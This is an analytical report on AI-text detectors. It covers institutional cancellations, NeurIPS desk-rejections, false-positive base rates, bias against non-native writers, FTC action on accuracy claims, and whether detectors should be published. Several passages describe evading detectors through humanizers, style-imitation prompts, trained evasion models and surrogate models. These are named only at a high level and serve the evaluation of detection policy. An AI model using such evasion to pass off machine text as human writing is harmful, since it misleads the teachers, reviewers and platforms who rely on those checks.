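Washington State University has published its reasoning in more detail. In autumn 2024, it ran 148,547 pieces of student work through Turnitin's detector. Davis (2026), in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software*, calculates that a 1% false-positive rate would mean about 1,485 false flags. This is slightly too high, because the rate applies only to human-written work. If a tenth of the work was machine-written, there would be about 1,337 false flags.

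Davis also reports that 33% of hearings about AI use between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser had no evidence besides the detector's output. Some of those students may have used AI, so this figure isn't an error rate. The university still forbids cases that rest on a detector alone. The Washington State University Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) records an objection to the decision, which is that some courses cannot replace written assignments with in-person assessment.

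### A conference that rejected papers on a detector's score

NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, required submissions to its position-paper track to be substantially human-written. The chairs ran 969 submissions through the detector Pangram 3.3.2. They rejected 178 (18.4%) without review and asked for proof that another 123 (12.7%) had followed the rule.

Pangram divides a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words and flags every window that scores above 0.75. The paper's score is the share of windows flagged. At these settings, 28.2% of the submissions scored 100%. A flagged window may contain some human writing, so the chairs switched to windows of about 100 words, which produced fewer high scores. Even among ten papers that ChatGPT had written for the test, only seven then scored 90% or more. The chairs applied these rules:

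| Score | Further condition | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | Rejected, normally without appeal | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had another rejected paper, or had submitted several papers alone | Rejected, normally without appeal | 79 |
| 50% or more | The authors declared no AI use, or made no declaration | Rejected, normally without appeal | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Rejected unless the authors proved compliance | 123 |

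As a control, the chairs tested 159 papers from a 2022 conference held before ChatGPT's release. At the default settings, none scored 50% or more. On its own, a control of this size can't rule out a false-positive rate as high as 1.9%, which would be about 18 of the 969 submissions. The audits the chairs cite put the rate below 0.1%, which would be about one submission.

The third rule could penalize honest authors. An author who truthfully declared using no AI but got a false score of 50% would be rejected without appeal, while one who admitted using AI and got the same score would not. Authors who could appeal had to supply a version history showing the paper before and after any AI edits. The chairs argue that the burden of proof belongs with authors because reviewers would otherwise bear the consequences, but an author who kept no drafts may struggle to meet it.

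One author desk-rejected by NeurIPS objected that the AI detector was uncalibrated and ran it on the chairs' own papers. The scores ranged from 24% to 69%, according to PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector*. They do not show that the detector was wrong, because the chairs may have used AI on those papers.

### Publishers and public accusations

The American Association for Cancer Research, which publishes ten journals, screened its submissions with a Pangram detector. The detector flagged 23% of abstracts and 5% of peer reviews from 2024, according to a report in *Nature* quoted by Slashdot. Fewer than 25% of authors had disclosed their use of AI, although the publisher requires disclosure.

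Requarth's *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* describes how the publisher Hachette cancelled the novel *Shy Girl*, which Pangram had flagged. Members of the public also run checks, and the Reuters Institute reports that people post detector results on social media to shame writers, journalists and politicians. Writers accused online have nobody to appeal to, unlike students accused by a university, who usually get a hearing.

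### Regulation of accuracy claims

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has acted against Workado's advertising of its AI-text detector. The company claimed that the detector was over 98% accurate on all types of AI-generated text, according to the Federal Register (2025). The National Law Review reports that independent testing found an accuracy of 53% on general-purpose text, which the FTC called "no better than a coin toss". The agency alleged that the underlying model worked only on academic writing, although Workado had marketed it for general use.

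The FTC approved its final order on 28 August 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Under the order, Workado may make claims about a detector's effectiveness only if it has competent and reliable evidence for them at the time. It must also keep that evidence, notify eligible customers and file compliance reports for four years, according to the FTC. The order applies only to Workado, sets no minimum accuracy and does not restrict what a university or employer does when a detector flags a text.

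### What a flag means among 10,000 submissions

Suppose an institution receives 10,000 texts, of which 1,000 are machine-written. Its detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the human texts. It flags 950 machine texts and 90 human ones, so 8.7% of its flags, or about one in 12, are false, even though its false-positive rate is 1%.

Now suppose that half of the machine users apply an attack that cuts their detection rate to 20%. The detector catches 475 of the 500 who don't use the attack and 100 of the 500 who do. It still flags 90 human texts, so 13.5% of its 665 flags are false. Of the machine users it catches, 83% didn't use the attack. Penalties therefore fall mostly on people who didn't know about evasion tools or chose not to use them.

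The attack also makes a pass weaker evidence that a person wrote the text. It raises the share of unflagged texts that are machine-written from 0.6% (50 of 8,960) to 4.6% (425 of 9,335).

The share of machine text matters more than the attack:

| Machine-written texts | False flags, no attack | False flags, half of users attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51% | 63% |
| 3% | 25% | 36% |
| 10% | 8.7% | 13.5% |
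| 15% | 5.6% | 9.0% |
| 30% | 2.4% | 3.9% |

For comparison with real submissions, Turnitin (2026) reports that its detector classified about 15% of essays submitted since October 2025 as more than 80% AI-written, up from an average of 3% when it launched the first version in April 2023. If the detector in the example were used in both periods, a flag would be much stronger evidence now than it was then. Turnitin's figures include its detector's errors, though.

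The false-positive rate has a similarly large effect. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.01% of human texts, it would flag about one of the 9,000 instead of 90. The best commercial detectors may be this accurate on some kinds of text, but an institution can't assume so without testing them on its own students' writing.

The risk also grows with repeated checks. If a student submits 40 assignments and each has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one is 33%. If the chance per assignment is 0.01%, it is 0.4%. In practice, a student's style stays similar from one assignment to the next, so the false flags would probably fall on fewer students, some of whom would face several accusations.

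*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that false positives accumulate across the essays in a university application, using applications submitted before ChatGPT's release. GPTZero and Pangram rarely labelled individual essays "AI", but the false-positive rate was higher for whole applications. It also rose when "mixed" labels counted as AI use. Counting mixed labels and relaxing GPTZero's confidence threshold together raised its false-positive rate per essay about tenfold.

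### A correct flag may still lead to a wrong decision

A detector estimates who wrote a text, but an institution often wants to know who did the thinking behind it. *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (Jessica Hullman, 2026) illustrates the difference with a simple model of a conference where 40% of authors write their own papers, 40% leave both the thinking and the writing to AI, and 20% have their own ideas but let AI write them up.

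An accurate detector flags nearly everyone in the last two groups, so two thirds of flagged papers come from authors who left the thinking to AI. Suppose that rejecting an acceptable paper is twice as bad as letting an unacceptable one through. Rejecting every flagged paper is worthwhile only if more than 2/(2 + 1), or two thirds, of them are unacceptable, so this example is exactly at the threshold. If the third group grows to 25% at the expense of the first, the share of flagged papers whose authors left the thinking to AI falls to 62%, and the conference should not reject on a flag alone. A more accurate detector would barely change this, because both groups used AI to write.

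NeurIPS avoided the problem by banning AI writing itself, regardless of who had the ideas. Many universities have no rule this clear. Palmer (2026), in *What's Really Fueling Higher Ed's AI "Witch Hunt"?*, reports that academics disagree about where acceptable help ends and dishonesty begins, and that fear of bias against AI users discourages many from disclosing how they used AI.

### False accusations and non-native writers

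The best-known evidence of bias is a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, which also appears as a chapter in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). They tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays as machine-generated, but they were almost perfect on essays by American eighth-graders.

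The likely cause was a limited vocabulary, which makes text more predictable. When the researchers had ChatGPT make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more native, the detectors flagged far fewer of them. When they had it simplify the words in the American essays, the detectors flagged more. ChatGPT had edited both sets of essays, so the detectors were responding more to word choice than to whether a machine was involved.

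People still cite the 61% figure as if it described current products, as in *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) and *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026). But detectors now differ greatly. *Style as a Confound* tested 13 open detectors on manuscripts that non-native academics wrote in 2018–2022, and compared the results with those for versions of the manuscripts edited by native speakers.

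| Detector | Original manuscripts flagged | Edited manuscripts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| DiVeye | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Some detectors rarely flag non-native authors' work as machine-written, while others flag nearly all of it. But the study used the detectors' default settings and had no comparable texts by native authors, so it can't show how much of the error is due to bias. RADAR and RoBERTa may flag most academic prose, whatever the author's native language. The drawback of Binoculars' low false-positive rate is that it also misses machine-written text, as it did with abstracts in GPTZero's tests.

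Less direct evidence exists about commercial detectors. According to Chambers and Kelley, Turnitin reported after the 2023 study that its detector treated native and non-native writers differently only on texts below its 300-word minimum. A low overall false-positive rate also limits how high the rate can be for any large group. If non-native writers wrote a fifth of the human texts in a test, and the detector flagged 0.1% of all the human texts, it flagged at most 0.5% of theirs. This limit is too loose to be useful if the test included few non-native writers. Newer commercial detectors have probably reduced the bias on longer texts, but an institution should still measure the false-positive rate separately for its own non-native writers.

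Other groups may face a smaller bias. Chambers and Kelley ran OpenAI's GPT-2 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts and found that it flagged 1.9% of those from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of those from general forums. The gap remained when they cut longer posts to 300 words (1.7% and 1.2%). The detector dates from 2019 and the researchers inferred autism from the choice of forum, so the result is weak evidence about how current products treat autistic writers.

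Fear of accusation also changes how people write. *Show, Don't TELL* (2026) cites reports of students who add typos, simplify their prose or run their own work through humanizers. Simplifying can backfire, since simpler word choices raised the false-positive rate in the 2023 experiment. Humanizers can too, because they replace some of the student's words with machine-generated ones, which a detector trained on such tools may recognise.

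### Should institutions rely on detectors?

Nicks and colleagues advised against continued reliance on detectors because they found that training a model to evade them takes few resources. Researchers who studied commercial detectors reached a similar conclusion, calling them "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts" (University of Florida, 2026). One of the researchers, Patrick Traynor, argues that people's careers are too important to leave to these tools.

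Jabarian and Imas (2025) are more favourable to detection in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. They propose that an institution first set a policy cap, the highest error rate it will tolerate, and then ask which detectors can meet it. Pangram was the only detector they tested that kept false positives to 0.5% or less without losing accuracy. A RoBERTa detector flagged between 30% and 78% of human texts as machine-generated, according to Tech & Learning's *Some AI Detection Tools Work Well, Others Fail, Says New Research*.

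Sources disagree partly because they discuss different products. Indicator points out that a widely cited 2023 study, which found 14 tools "neither accurate nor reliable", did not include Pangram. The detectors that Nicks and colleagues attacked also date from 2023, but their argument doesn't depend entirely on those versions, because later attacks have evaded newer detectors.

The two sides also emphasise different errors. Evasion attacks make detectors miss more machine-generated texts but don't add false positives. They are therefore a strong argument against treating a pass as proof of human authorship, but a weaker one against treating a flag as evidence of machine authorship. In the worked example, the attack raised the share of flags that were false only from 8.7% to 13.5%.

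Evasion does not always require a special tool. Epoch AI showed three chat models five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of the results, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. On scientific writing, the detectors missed 24% to 29%, and Pangram missed 48% of the scientific passages written by Gemini. These figures count a verdict of "mixed" as a miss. A conference that screens papers should expect to miss many authors who give a model writing samples to imitate.

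Dropping detectors doesn't end false accusations, because teachers still form suspicions without them. Davis cites research in which even people experienced with AI wrongly identified 4% or more of human texts as machine-written. A fair comparison therefore has to weigh the detector's errors against those of whatever replaces it.

A flag can serve as one piece of evidence. In the example without an attack, a machine text is 95 times as likely as a human text to be flagged, so a flag raises the odds of machine authorship from 1 to 9 to about 11 to 1. Suppose the student also cannot explain the essay, and that this is ten times as common among students who used a machine as among those who did not. If the flag and this failure are independent evidence, the odds rise to about 106 to 1. A teacher's feeling that the prose sounds robotic adds much less, because the same features probably triggered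 the detector. A second detector may add little for the same reason.

Some critics would rather change the assessment than improve the detector. Goldbach, who used to build plagiarism-detection tools, points out that a plagiarism checker can show a matching source, while an AI detector gives only a number. He wants universities to assess how students develop and defend their work. He cites research by England's higher education regulator and Advance HE, based on 244 staff and 91 students, which found that students could use AI to complete many assessments to a high standard with little engagement. Supervised exams and oral questioning address that problem directly, but they take staff time and don't suit every course.

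### Where an adaptive opponent matters

Fraud and influence campaigns are the hardest cases. Dycke and colleagues consider whole-document detectors suitable for finding propaganda and bot networks, because a machine usually writes such texts from start to finish. But the people running these campaigns can spread the cost of an attack over thousands of messages and see which accounts avoid removal. Dhingra and Pruthi's attack with a base model raised the cost of a response by up to 30 times, which might deter a student but not a fraudster who expects a large payment from one message.

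A platform can still use a detector to catch careless operators, as long as it doesn't treat unflagged messages as safe. It also has evidence that rewording can't change, such as when accounts were created, where their links lead and whether they post in coordination. Legitimate users also write with AI, so a flag alone doesn't establish fraud.

Evasion matters less when researchers want to estimate how much of a collection is machine-written. They don't need to judge any individual text correctly if they know the detector's average error rates:

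estimated share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

In the example without an attack, the detector flags 10.4% of texts, and the formula gives (0.104 − 0.01)/(0.95 − 0.01) = 10%, the true share. If half of the users attack and the researchers don't know it, the detector flags 6.65% and the estimate falls to 6%. Widespread evasion can therefore make a stable share appear to decline. However, most writers of web pages or peer reviews have had little reason to hide from a researcher's detector.

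Researchers can check a detector's false-positive rate on texts written before ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues did this with archived web pages. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) describes a similar check at ICLR, another machine-learning conference. A detector judged 21% of the conference's recent peer reviews to be fully AI-generated, but labelled nearly all the reviews from 2022 fully human-written. False positives alone can't easily explain a difference that large.

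Such estimates may become less reliable once people know that a flag has consequences. Hullman warns that authors will put effort into avoiding whatever the detector reacts to, which doesn't improve their research. If a smaller share of papers is flagged next year, after the NeurIPS rejections, fewer authors may be using AI to write, or more of them may be hiding it.

Who runs the measurement also matters. Requarth criticises a study that found AI-generated text in 9% of US news articles because four of its authors worked for Pangram, whose detector it used. This is a reason to repeat the study with other detectors and independent researchers, though it doesn't make the estimate wrong.

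### Should companies publish their detectors?

A published detector is easier to test and challenge. *DeBERTa-Sentinel* (2026) presents a detector that highlights the tokens behind its verdict. The paper argues that people need to understand automated decisions in order to contest them. Its claim that the detector outperforms commercial products is weak, because it compares its results with figures from other studies on different texts. The argument about contesting decisions doesn't depend on that comparison, but a list of suspicious words doesn't prove who wrote them.

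Closed detectors make outside testing expensive and hard to repeat. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on only a sample of their archived pages, and on at most 750 words of each, because the company charges by the word. Epoch AI had to specify which versions it tested because vendors can update their products without notice. A student accused of using AI may therefore be unable to have the essay checked again by the same version of the detector a few months later.

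Publishing a detector gives attackers its gradient and unlimited free queries, and the operator can no longer see them experimenting. Keeping it secret mostly slows attackers down, though, because they can train a surrogate on its verdicts. The delay may be worthwhile against spammers who have to keep up with frequent updates to the detector.

Publishing a detector has few disadvantages when it is used for research on existing texts, because their authors can't rewrite them to fool it. Publishing a fraud filter is riskier, so its operator could keep the model private and give independent testers full access under contract. Where a flag can damage someone's career or degree, the vendor should at least preserve the version that produced it and let the accused person's expert test it. Davis also objects that Turnitin shows its result to instructors but not to students. Letting students check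 their work before submission would fix this, but it would also give anyone trying to evade the detector the verdicts they need.
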